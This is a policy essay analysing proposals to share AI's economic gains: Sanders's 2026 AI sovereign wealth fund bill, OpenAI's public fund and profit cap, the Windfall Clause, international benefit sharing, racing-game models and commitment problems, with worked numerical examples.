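In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would put a 50% tax, payable in shares, on companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI. The tax would cover developers of large AI models as well as data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses would have to split off the AI part within 90 days. The shares would go into a public wealth fund, which is publicly governed and pays returns to citizens or public programmes. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important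 AI activity payable in equity* that Sanders stressed in a speech on 1 June that he wanted to tax the companies' stock and not their profits. That matters because some AI companies have no profits yet.

A company has to pay the tax by issuing new shares, which makes "50%" ambiguous. American Action Forum's *An end to AI competition* points out that the tax is less straightforward than it looks. If a company with 100 shares issued 50 new ones to the government, the government would own 50 out of 150, or one third. If it issued 100 new ones, the government would own 100 out of 200, or half. The bill requires the Treasury to hold 50% of all shares immediately after the company has paid, so the company must issue 100. Someone who owned 10% of the company before the tax would own 5% afterwards.

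#### Seven trillion dollars and a thousand dollars

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimated in a press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that a 5% yearly payout could give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,029 each for about 340 million people. But a 3% fall in the value of the shares would bring the payment below $1,000.

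If a half stake in the companies is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth $14 trillion in total. Most of this can't come from companies like Anthropic. A half stake in Anthropic at its listing price was worth about $750 billion, and 5% of that would pay each American about $110 a year. The estimate depends on the much larger group of companies that make chips and run data centres.

It's harder to see where the cash would come from. Under the bill, payouts must never require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come mainly from the companies' dividends. To give the fund $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay $700 billion to all their shareholders. If they paid out 1% of their value instead, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 per person, and Congress would have to find the rest elsewhere. Congress would also decide how to divide the money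 between direct payments and things like health care, education and housing, so spending more on those would make the cheques smaller.

Sanders's office argues that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would not lose invested money, but people who had come to rely on the payments would lose income. If share prices fell by half and stayed there, a $1,029 payment would fall to about $515.

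#### Who would vote the shares

The bill is the only one of these proposals that would give the public substantial control as well as money. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares and put its representatives on the companies' boards. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, and the bill would protect them from lawsuits when pursuing these goals reduces profits.

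The companies would have to hand over new shares of every class in proportion. Read literally, that includes the special shares that control Anthropic, so the commission would get half the votes in each class. With half, it could block anything that needs a majority. It couldn't pass anything if all the other shareholders opposed it, but in large companies many small shareholders don't vote. If a fifth of the other votes weren't cast, the commission could outvote the rest 50 to 40.

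Under the bill, the president would choose each of the commission's seven members from a list, subject to Senate confirmation. The Senate majority leader would draw up the lists for four seats, and the speaker of the House would draw up the other three. For some seats they would have to consult the opposition's senior member on a committee. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. Sanders's office describes the nominees as coming from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, but a president and a Senate leader from the same party could fill four seats with their allies, who could outvote the other three. The president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

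Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but one provision of the bill could defeat much of that purpose. It forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies in any way that has the effect of coordinating how they compete. Owning half of every leading developer would in theory let the commission make them all pause together, though a joint pause would probably break this rule. The commission could still ask one company to pause, but its rivals would then overtake it.

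#### Objections and replies

The American Action Forum expects the bill to slow innovation. The strongest support for that view is that the "one-time tax" would also apply to any shares a company issues later, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone 1000 a month* (2026) points out. Otherwise, new shares would gradually shrink the public's half.

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, and the fund owns half of it. The company raises $10 billion by selling new shares, so it is now worth $110 billion. The fund must still own half, which is now $55 billion. The new investors own $10 billion, the amount they paid. The earlier private owners are left with $45 billion, down from $50 billion, so every dollar the company raises costs them 50 cents. The same happens when a company pays its researchers in shares. Companies would probably sell fewer shares and borrow more, and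 debt is risky for a business whose income is hard to predict.

Congress could fix this by exempting shares that a company sells for cash. The fund's stake in the example would then fall from 50% to about 45%, and shrink further with each new sale. That seems better for the public than a rule that discourages investment in companies the public half owns.

Critics also object to the government owning so much of an industry. Reason presents the bill as a seizure, and Thierer's argument about political pressure on what AI tells people is stronger against a half share than a small one. Supporters reply that wealth funds are common. The bill lists more than 100 of them in 67 countries, and six American states whose funds hold over $300 billion. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund for decades.

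These precedents support the payments better than they support the votes. Alaska's fund began with oil money, but it doesn't run the oil companies. Even its payments have been unsteady, at $3,284 per person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Payments from a fund that held only AI shares would probably vary more, because its companies would rise and fall together.

Another objection is that the payments would give voters a reason to oppose safety rules. If a pause in AI development halved share prices, a family of four would lose about $2,000 a year. But somebody will own these shares in any case, and the present owners have far more to lose from a pause and are far fewer, so they find it easier to organise against one.

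The case for the bill begins with the same idea as Jacobin's case for nationalisation, that AI came from humanity's collective work. This is a good argument for paying people besides the shareholders. It is weaker as an argument for 50% than for, say, 20%, and it doesn't justify paying only Americans when people everywhere contributed to that work.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (June 2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, although the general idea of sharing AI profits had supporters in the industry. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding his veto would require two thirds of each house.

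### OpenAI's fund and smaller public stakes

Sanders cites OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of an AI wealth fund, but OpenAI's version is very different from his. In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would hold long-term investments in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI. Every citizen could receive part of the returns, including people who own no shares now. According to EconoTimes, the paper leaves open how to finance the fund.

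If nobody knows whether the gains will go to AI developers, chipmakers or the hospitals and factories that use AI, a fund that owns a little of each has an advantage, because it will get something in every case. But it would gain less than Sanders's fund if a single AI company became dominant, because most of its other investments might then lose value.

Financing is the harder problem, since the government would have to buy the investments. Paying each person $1,000 a year at a 5% payout rate would require $20,000 of assets per person, or close to $7 trillion nationwide. If the government invested $100 billion a year at a 7% return, it would take about 26 years to reach that amount, even if the fund paid nothing out until then. A fund that starts this slowly would help little in an intelligence explosion. Companies could speed it up by donating shares, which would make OpenAI's proposal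 more like Anthropic's fund with a public board.

Small stakes bring in little money unless the company grows enormously. A 1% stake in a company worth $1.5 trillion is worth $15 billion. Paid out at 5% a year, it would give each American about $2.20 annually. A 5% stake would give them $11, or $110 if the company grew tenfold. If a company offers the government such a stake, the public should probably care less about the money than about any rights that come with the stake.

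The government might also want the rights more than the money. Trump has talked about stakes in AI companies. If those came with rights like the ones his administration has in U.S. Steel, they would give power to whichever official exercises the rights, and citizens might never receive a cheque. Whether such a stake would share the gains depends partly on whether the law requires the government to pay anything out.

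### Comparing the rules

| | Windfall Clause | Anthropic's fund | Sanders bill | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Yearly profits | Shares in one company | Shares in all large AI companies | A mixture of investments |
| When sharing starts | At 0.1% of world output, but mostly above 1% | The fund has its shares, but no payout date | After the law passes | When somebody finances it |
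| How much | Nothing at first, up to half of each extra dollar | 5%, with later additions if the board agrees | 50% | Undecided |
| Who chooses the recipients | The distributor | Anthropic | Congress | Undecided, but citizens would benefit |
| Votes for the public | None | None | Half | Undecided |

One way to compare a profit rule with a shareholding is to convert both into a share of one year's profits. The comparison is approximate because it ignores taxes and assumes that shareholders eventually receive all the profits. A 5% stake is worth 5% of profits whatever the company earns, while the Windfall Clause takes 0.8% of a small company's profits and 34% of a very large one's.

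The 5% stake gives away more than the clause until profits reach about 1.3% of world output, or $1.3 trillion a year in a $100 trillion economy. A 15% stake gives away more until they reach about 3.8%. A 50% stake always gives away more, because the clause never takes more than half of any dollar of profit and takes much less of the first dollars.

The choice between a small stake and the clause therefore depends on how rich the company gets. Even a modest stake is better for the public if the company becomes very successful but has many competitors. If it takes over a large part of the world economy, the clause is better than anything Anthropic has firmly promised so far. A company could also do both. If it gave the public 5% of its shares now and signed the clause, the public would get about 37% of its profits when those equaled 20% of world output, assuming the clause's payment came out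 first.

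## Sharing the gains with people in other countries

The $350 billion a year that Senator Sanders's office expects from his AI wealth fund is about $1,000 for each American, or about $43 for each person in the world. Paying everyone in the world the American amount would cost roughly $8.4 trillion a year, because the world has about 24 times as many people as the United States.

One person in ten lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day, according to *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026). For them, $43 is at least two weeks' income. If the whole $350 billion went to this poorest tenth, each person would get about $430 a year.

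### What a country can receive

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 report by Dennis, Manning and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes between sharing access to AI systems, sharing the resources to build them, and sharing money. It treats company shares as a kind of money, but shareholders have a legal claim on future profits, while people who receive payments depend on the payer to continue them.

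| What the recipient gets | What they can do with it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| AI services over the internet | Whatever the provider allows | The provider or its government |
| A downloadable model | Run it and adapt it | Nobody, though improvements may stop |
| Cloud computing | Run and train their own models | The cloud company or its government |
| Chips in their own country | The same, without asking the cloud company | Nobody directly, though suppliers can refuse to replace them |
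| Skills | Build, adapt and repair AI systems | Nobody, but trained people may emigrate |
| Money | Buy anything, including AI | The payer, before each payment |
| Shares | Collect dividends, sell them, perhaps vote | The company's home government, by freezing or seizing them |

Access to AI is the easiest thing to share, since companies already want customers. Dennis and colleagues concede that market forces may spread AI well enough to make a formal scheme unnecessary. But in early 2025 a paid ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. Lower prices also would not help the roughly one third of the world's people who had no reliable internet.

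Access can also make a country dependent. If its tax office and clinics run on a foreign company's AI, the company's home government can cut them off, as the United States did to foreign users of Anthropic's best models in June 2026. A downloaded model would be a useful backup for a country with enough chips to run it.

A country with its own computing capacity can build AI for its own languages, diseases and crops. But chips are of limited use without engineers, data and reliable electricity, so a donor who supplies only one of these may achieve little. A training programme may mostly supply foreign laboratories if there are no good local jobs. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

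Money is the most flexible way to share the gains. The Future of Life Institute started the Windfall Trust as a project to create an income floor for everyone in the world, beginning with the most economically vulnerable, and was turning it into a separate non-profit in late 2024. Yelizarova, one of the Trust's founding researchers, develops the idea in *The Missing Institution*. She proposes a "global dividend", regular payments to individuals from something like a sovereign wealth fund for the whole world. The payments would reach the poorest communities first and expand as the fund grew.

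The Windfall Clause payment of about $100 for each person on Earth would be about $1,000 each if it went only to the poorest tenth. That would nearly double the income of someone living on $3 a day.

Yelizarova wants people to have a legal right to the dividend, and compares two American schemes. Alaska can reduce its oil dividend when the state is short of money. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, protects the payments under tribal law, and keeps children's shares in trust until they grow up. Each scheme serves one community with its own courts. A worldwide fund would need a court where a farmer in Malawi could sue it, and nobody has worked out which court that would be.

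The money could come from shares in AI companies, from taxes, or from a fee on large firms that automate much of their workforce. AI providers would charge the fee as a condition of access to their best models. Yelizarova admits that this depends on whether the providers are willing to coordinate, and a provider that didn't charge the fee could take the others' customers.

The Trust now works mainly on preparing governments. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls it a "policy accelerator". According to Partnership on AI's *planning for more than one future*, the Trust and the Partnership brought 46 leaders from AI companies, unions, civil society and international bodies to Washington in July 2026 to plan for two very different AI futures.

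Dennis and colleagues describe a public body, perhaps run by several governments, that would buy shares in AI companies and their suppliers and pay out the dividends internationally. Because the body would own the shares, its payments wouldn't depend on a new decision every year. Its income would probably be highest when AI was disrupting economies the most.

Giving shares directly to individuals is riskier. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Most people needed cash and knew little about markets, so they sold the vouchers cheaply to brokers, and a few buyers became oligarchs. Yelizarova thinks Czechoslovakia did better with a similar scheme because its government explained the scheme to the public and its economy was steadier. A fund that holds the shares for everyone would avoid this problem, but whoever ran it would control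 any votes attached to the shares.

### Sharing because it is fair

Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from technologies that transform the world. They introduce this claim with two cases. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a London family of barber-surgeons, invented obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. The family kept the design secret for more than three generations. In 1959 Volvo let every other carmaker use its new three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

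The argument from the "global tree of knowledge" fits AI especially well because developers build on centuries of mathematics and science and train their systems on what millions of people have written. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people who merely happen to benefit from a public good don't owe anything for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that this doesn't apply to AI companies, because they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell products made from it. Yelizarova suggests that the public could give AI companies the broad copyright exemptions they want in exchange for a secure income.

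Not everybody has contributed to AI, though. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider young children and remote islanders, and argue that because nobody can measure each person's contribution, the most practical way to repay contributors is to pay everyone. That is a good reason to include people when in doubt, but it doesn't show that everyone should get the same amount. They accept that inventors may deserve more than others, and reject only the idea that the benefits belong exclusively to inventors.

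People put at risk by an AI project have a claim to a share of its gains, even if they contributed nothing to it. Suppose a project has a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. The expected number of deaths is about 8.2 million, of which 7.9 million are outside the United States. AI companies have little reason to take these people into account. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models competing AI companies and assumes that each considers only its own losses from the danger it creates.

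Paying people for a risk they never accepted is better than nothing, but it doesn't replace their consent. Someone who takes this argument seriously should want the danger reduced first, and should want the people exposed to it to have a say. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh separate the claim to material benefit from any right to help govern the technology. In practice, many countries have had neither. According to a UN count cited by Dennis and colleagues, 118 countries took part in none of seven recent international AI agreements and initiatives.

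### Sharing as a bargain

A leading country could also offer a share of the gains in exchange for something it wants, such as a rival's agreement to stop racing. To see when this would work, suppose that winning the race is worth 100 points and losing is worth nothing. The rival has a 20% chance of winning. If both race, they cut corners, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If the rival stops, the leader can be more careful, and the risk falls to 2%.

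| | Leader's expected points | Rival's expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 72 | 18 |
| The rival stops and gets nothing | 98 | 0 |
| The rival stops and gets a 22% share | 76 | 22 |

Without an offer from the leader, the rival races. Both sides do better than they would by racing if the leader offers the rival a 22% share of the gains, or any share between about 18.4% and 26.5%. This range exists only because a deal lowers the risk of catastrophe. If racing were no more dangerous than stopping, 20% would be both the least the rival would accept and the most the leader would offer.

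The rival also has to believe the promise. If it thinks there is only an even chance that the leader will pay, a 22% share is worth about 11 points to it, and it races. Even the largest share the leader would offer would keep it from racing only if it puts the chance of payment at 69% or more.

Even a rival that fears a catastrophe would need to be offered a share of the prize to stop racing. If the risk of catastrophe from racing were 50% instead of 10%, the rival would still rather race, for 10 points, than stop for nothing. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds something similar in a model of two players deciding when to deploy AGI. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it, so its size doesn't affect when they deploy. In that model, splitting the prize can remove the pressure to deploy too early. In the example above, though, more danger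 does reduce the share the rival would accept, to about a tenth of the prize at 50% risk.

Gan's model also suggests that the prize matters a lot. In the model, the contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the extra catastrophe risk from racing if development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and 44% if that chance is 25%. These are illustrative scenarios about companies, and countries may behave differently.

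*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more hopeful about cooperation without payment. In its example, two powers get 5 points each if they cooperate and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each power does better by cooperating if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to cooperate, so good inspections might be enough. But if racing alone were worth 7 points, each power would race whatever the other did, and somebody would have to offer a share or threaten a penalty. The disagreement is largely about how good it would be to win alone, which depends on whether the winner could control the AI it had built.

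Sharing technology can change how much of the prize the leader must give a rival to reach a deal. If the leader shares chips or training methods, and this raises the rival's chance of winning from 20% to 40%, the rival can demand 37% of the prize instead of 18%. Dennis and colleagues mention models of AI competition in which shared technology draws a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Export controls that cut the rival's chance to 10% would lower the share it can demand to about 9%. Dennis and colleagues worry that powerful states might impose such controls on weaker countries so that they can offer relief later.

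The usual proposal for countries outside the race is to give them access to AI if they follow certain rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests an international AI organisation that could offer its members safe AI if they adopt stricter regulation or limit military uses. Belfield proposes an inspection agency that would also spread AI's benefits.

Bargaining would bring the least to the people who need the money most. In the example, a country with one chance in 1,000 of winning would settle for less than 0.1% of the prize. Poor countries can offer other things, such as minerals or a promise not to host secret data centres, but most have little leverage. A leader who shared for purely strategic reasons might pay China a lot and Malawi almost nothing, so the case for paying Malawi rests mainly on fairness.

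### Voters, dangerous uses and dictators

Voters will probably want their own country to be paid first. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries met the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid. Companies also start with their home countries. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) describes its principles as global but begins with the United States, because the company is based there and Americans use Claude the most.

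A country can put its own citizens first and still share some of the gains with foreigners. If a tenth of the $350 billion went abroad, each American's payment would fall from $1,029 to $926, or by about $2 a week. If that tenth went to the poorest 10% of the world's people, each would get $43, the same as from an equal worldwide split of the whole sum. Legislators would find this much easier to defend than an equal split, especially if they agreed to it before anyone had received the larger cheque.

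Sharing could also spread dangerous capabilities. People who have a copy of a model might use it to develop weapons or run a surveillance system, and nobody can recall the copies. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) treats preventing this spread as part of benefit sharing, alongside redistribution and technology transfer. Different forms of sharing carry different risks. AI that does one job, such as diagnosing a disease or forecasting a harvest, is fairly safe to give away. Companies can offer stronger models over the internet with limits on their use, and cloud providers can check that nobody is training a dangerous model on donated computing capacity. But these arrangements let the provider switch the service off, so a country worried about that may be better off with money or shares.

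Some recipients live under dictators. If the fund paid governments, the dictator of a country of 30 million people would receive about $1.3 billion a year, at $43 a person, and could spend it on the secret police. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh criticise international rules that let political elites take their countries' natural resources for themselves, and elites could take AI money paid to governments in the same way. Paying individuals directly would avoid much of this. If a ruler confiscated the payments, the fund could hold further payments in trust until they could reach people safely, much as the Cherokee scheme does for children.

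Paying people directly doesn't help when the share is part of a bargain with a dictator. Only the government can stop its own AI project, so the deal has to satisfy the government, which may care more about staying in power than about its citizens' incomes. A leader might reasonably decide that paying such a government is better than racing against it. But the payment could help the dictator stay in power, and the people living under him would be worse off because of a deal that made everyone else safer.

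## How to judge whether a promise to share will be kept

A growing AI company needs engineers to work for it, investors to fund it and officials to approve its data centres, so a promise to share its future gains earns goodwill. Once the company dominates, it may need none of these people, but that is when the payments fall due. Economists call this a commitment problem. Someone wants others to rely on a promise, but everyone can see that the person will have little reason to keep it later.

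A promise to share profits can become less reliable as the profits grow. Suppose a company promises the public 10% of its profits. In an early year it makes $10 billion, so it owes $1 billion, and breaking the promise would cost it perhaps $20 billion in lost customers, resignations and legal trouble. Years later it makes $8 trillion and owes $800 billion. If its customers have nowhere else to go, AI does the staff's work and the government depends on its systems, then breaking the promise might cost it almost nothing.

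### Why elites gave away the vote

Ruling elites faced a similar problem in the nineteenth century, when most Western countries extended the vote and then began to redistribute far more income. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the elites extended the vote to prevent revolution, and that handing out money instead would not have worked because a payment today doesn't guarantee one tomorrow.

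For example, suppose workers can organise a revolution in only one year out of ten, perhaps after a lost war. In that year the elite will pay each worker up to $100 to keep the peace. In the other nine years it has no reason to pay, so workers expect an average of at most $10 a year, whatever the elite promises. If they think a revolution would bring them $40 a year, they will revolt. With the vote, they could also set taxes in the other nine years. If they expect that to bring them $50 a year, they will accept the vote instead of revolting, and the elite will lose less than it would in a revolution.

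If workers could threaten revolution in five years out of ten, they could expect $50 a year from temporary payments, and the elite could keep its monopoly on power. Something like this happened in Britain and Prussia, where ruling elites used trade concessions to hold off democracy, according to the University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy*. Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected the mathematics of the first proposition in their paper, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) is a comment on that correction.

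With AI, as in politics, a payment is much weaker evidence than a transfer of power that a promise to share will be kept. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) stress that political institutions affect who will hold power in future, as well as who benefits today. If an AI company pays everyone $1,000 this year, that is little evidence of what it will pay next year. If it gives them votes that can replace its directors, they have some means of getting next year's payment.

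Elites extended the vote because they were afraid, but a dominant power with a loyal automated army might have nobody to fear. It would probably have to bind itself to sharing before it became dominant. Voters also kept some of the strength that had won them the vote, since they still worked in the factories and served in the army. Without such strength, people can lose what they have won. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson mention many military coups in Latin America that aimed specifically to reduce redistribution.

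A rival explanation relies less on fear. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) argues that elites gave other people secure property rights because this encouraged those people to invest. This explanation is no more reassuring, because a power whose AI does all the work and earns all the money would not need other people's investment either.

### The intelligence curse

A state that no longer needs its citizens' work might neglect them. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30%, and spending $10,000 on a child's schooling raises the child's lifetime wages by $50,000. The government gets $15,000 back. If AI does most of the work and the same schooling raises wages by only $5,000, the government gets back $1,500, and it will pay for the schooling only if it cares about the child.

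In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect states and companies to stop investing in people for this reason. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries that depend on oil or minerals to raise ordinary people's living standards less than more diverse economies do. The intelligence curse could set in before AI does most of the work, because it depends on where the government gets its money. In Chile around 1900, nitrates and iodine made up about 14% of the economy but brought in about half of the government's revenue.

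Norway is the usual counterexample. It found oil in 1969 and has put much of the proceeds into a public fund, and its people are among the richest in the world. But when it found oil, it already had independent courts, strong unions, an honest civil service, and universal suffrage, which dated from 1913. Voters who wanted a share of the oil money could vote out the government that collected it. Most Norwegian adults also still work and pay taxes, so the state still depends on them.

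In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put part of the state's oil revenue into a permanent fund, whose capital the legislature cannot spend. The constitution does not protect the yearly dividend paid to residents from the fund. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that dividends have to compete for money in the ordinary budget. The capital is more secure than the dividend because the legislature could spend it only if voters approved another constitutional amendment.

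Some Gulf monarchies are a better precedent for rulers sharing wealth with people who can't vote them out. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates give their citizens well-paid government jobs, free health care and other benefits. But close to nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work and get few of these benefits. Oil money let the rulers choose whom to be generous to.

These cases suggest that countries can avoid the curse if they have strong institutions first. That is encouraging for the United States and its allies, which already do. But AI might replace judges, tax inspectors and soldiers, which oil never did in Norway. Drago and Laine would rather not depend on promises. They want developers to build technology that keeps people useful, which would preserve people's bargaining power, at least until a company or country that automated everything could undercut the ones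 that didn't.

### Could sharing be too cheap to refuse?

A more hopeful argument is that a dominant power would be rich enough to make everyone comfortable at a trivial cost. Giving each of the world's 8.2 billion people $10,000 a year would cost $82 trillion, which is most of a $100 trillion world economy. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger, the same payment would take 0.8% of it, or 0.08% if the economy grew a thousandfold. Even a selfish ruler might pay that much to avoid trouble or gain a good reputation.

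This works only if the ruler cares about other people at least a little and does not want them poor. Someone who enjoys power over others may find poverty useful, since people who depend on next month's payment are easier to command. The ruler also has to feel safe, because a power that still fears a rival might want every spare chip for its army. And some things, such as land, would stay scarce even in a very rich economy, so letting people keep their homes and farms could be a bigger sacrifice than it looks in money terms.

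Most rich countries fall short of the UN's 0.7% target for foreign aid, which is not very reassuring about people's willingness to make small sacrifices. But countries a hundred times richer would miss that money much less, so this is only weak evidence against the argument that a very rich power would share its gains.

Goodwill also has to last through changes of leadership. If each new leader has a 95% chance of keeping up the payments, there is about a 36% chance that 20 leaders in a row will do so.

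If sharing will be cheap, making a binding commitment to share should be cheap too. A founder who expects to give everyone a good life for 0.8% of future wealth could irrevocably commit 0.8% of the company today. There can be good reasons not to, such as uncertainty about how best to use the money. But the smaller the sacrifice, the more a refusal to commit should worry people who are counting on the promise.

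### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2019. It was then a nonprofit that needed billions of dollars for computing, so it set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. According to OpenAI (2019), the first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and everything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. TechCrunch noted that this was high, since a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion to reach the cap. Later investors negotiated their own caps. Microsoft was not in the first round, according to Fortune (2019), and in 2021 Altman said the multiple had fallen to single digits.

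OpenAI designed the cap for the case in which it became spectacularly successful. If it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff. It warned in the same announcement, "we may update our implementation as the world changes."

The updates began within a few years. By 2023 The Economist had reported a rule change that would let the cap rise. In May 2025 OpenAI said it would remove caps altogether and give everyone ordinary shares. According to Fortune (2025), Altman said that demand for AI tools was much greater than expected, and that easier access to capital would help OpenAI make acquisitions and do "other normal things companies would do". OpenAI also had investors to satisfy, since those in its two latest funding rounds could reportedly reclaim tens of billions of dollars if it didn't loosen the nonprofit's control by certain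 dates.

In a letter to staff, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure had made sense when it looked as if a single AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many great AGI companies. This is a strange reason to drop the cap, because it matters most if one company dominates after all. If many companies compete, hardly any investors will earn enough to reach a high cap, so keeping it costs little. But investors do pay for a small chance of an enormous return, so even a cap that probably won't apply makes shares harder to sell.

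The cap may also have been close to taking effect for the earliest investors. If they bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion, a hundredfold gain would have come at about $300 billion, roughly its valuation in spring 2025. The real threshold would have been higher, because each new funding round reduced their share.

In October 2025, after almost a year of negotiation with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI's nonprofit exchanged its claim on the excess profits for a 26% stake. To compare the two, suppose the caps limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total. This figure is invented because OpenAI never published the total.

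| Total the company ever pays out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

With these numbers, the stake is better for the nonprofit until payouts reach about $1.35 trillion, but the cap is much better if OpenAI comes to dominate. The Foundation also has a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI calls the extra amount "significant", but PitchBook (2026) notes that the number of shares is undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference it would make up.

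In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz argues that the nonprofit gave up most of the company's future profits for far less than they were worth. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), says the Foundation now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". He has a point. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, while a claim on profits above a cap might have paid nothing for decades. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the Foundation started with a $25 billion spending commitment. The public got something sooner but gave up most of its claim on the very large profits the cap was designed for.

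### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying its nonprofit purpose. He wanted any damages to go to OpenAI's charity and Altman to be removed from the board. OpenAI said that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk, who now owned a competitor, was suing because he had failed to get control. In a motion before the trial, OpenAI (2025) also argued that Musk lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim, and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce.

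On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported, so the trial left open whether OpenAI had broken its promise. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder (2026). Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, expect that court to consider only a narrow legal point.

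The case shows how hard it is to sue over a promise that changes a little at a time. OpenAI added a profit-making company in 2019, later loosened its cap on investors' returns, and dropped the cap in 2025. Someone who sues after the first change can't show much harm, but the deadline to sue may pass before the last one. The law professors Murray and Andhov conclude that it is hard to rely on private individuals to hold nonprofits to their purposes. Musk was one of very few people with both a plausible claim and the money for a three-week trial, and he was also a competitor with his own reasons to sue.

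Attorneys general don't have those problems. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit in 2025 and instead negotiated with OpenAI, winning safety commitments that the suit did not. But an attorney general answers to voters in one state and has to decide how much pressure to put on an important local employer. The people in other countries whom OpenAI promised to benefit had no representative in the negotiations.

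### Would companies sign a Windfall Clause, and stay in it?

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use game theory in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* to ask whether competing companies would want to sign such a promise and whether they would regret it.

In the underlying race model, each company has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e. The number e, called enmity, measures how bad it is to lose, and at e = 1 the losers get nothing, as they would in a disaster.

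Suppose there are two companies, e is 0.5, and both know that the leader's capability is 0.2 higher. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − 0.2. Its expected payoff is then about s − 0.2, compared with 0.5s if it accepts defeat. The leader stays ahead only if the follower does at least as well by accepting defeat, so s can be at most 0.4. With s at 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60%.

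Now both companies promise to give away part of the prize if they win. Suppose each values a dollar given to the chosen causes at 80 cents, whoever gives it. Losing then hurts less, because the loser also cares about the donations, and the follower has less reason to cut corners. The formulas give these results:

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
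|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Bova and colleagues find, over a wide range of assumptions, that both companies gain from a large pledge because it makes the race safer. In one typical race between two companies that don't yet know who is ahead, signing is worthwhile even if they must pledge everything, as long as they consider the donations no more than about 40% as bad as a disaster. With more competitors, the race is more dangerous and companies have more reason to sign. Because some companies would rather let others sign, the clause takes effect only when everyone has joined.

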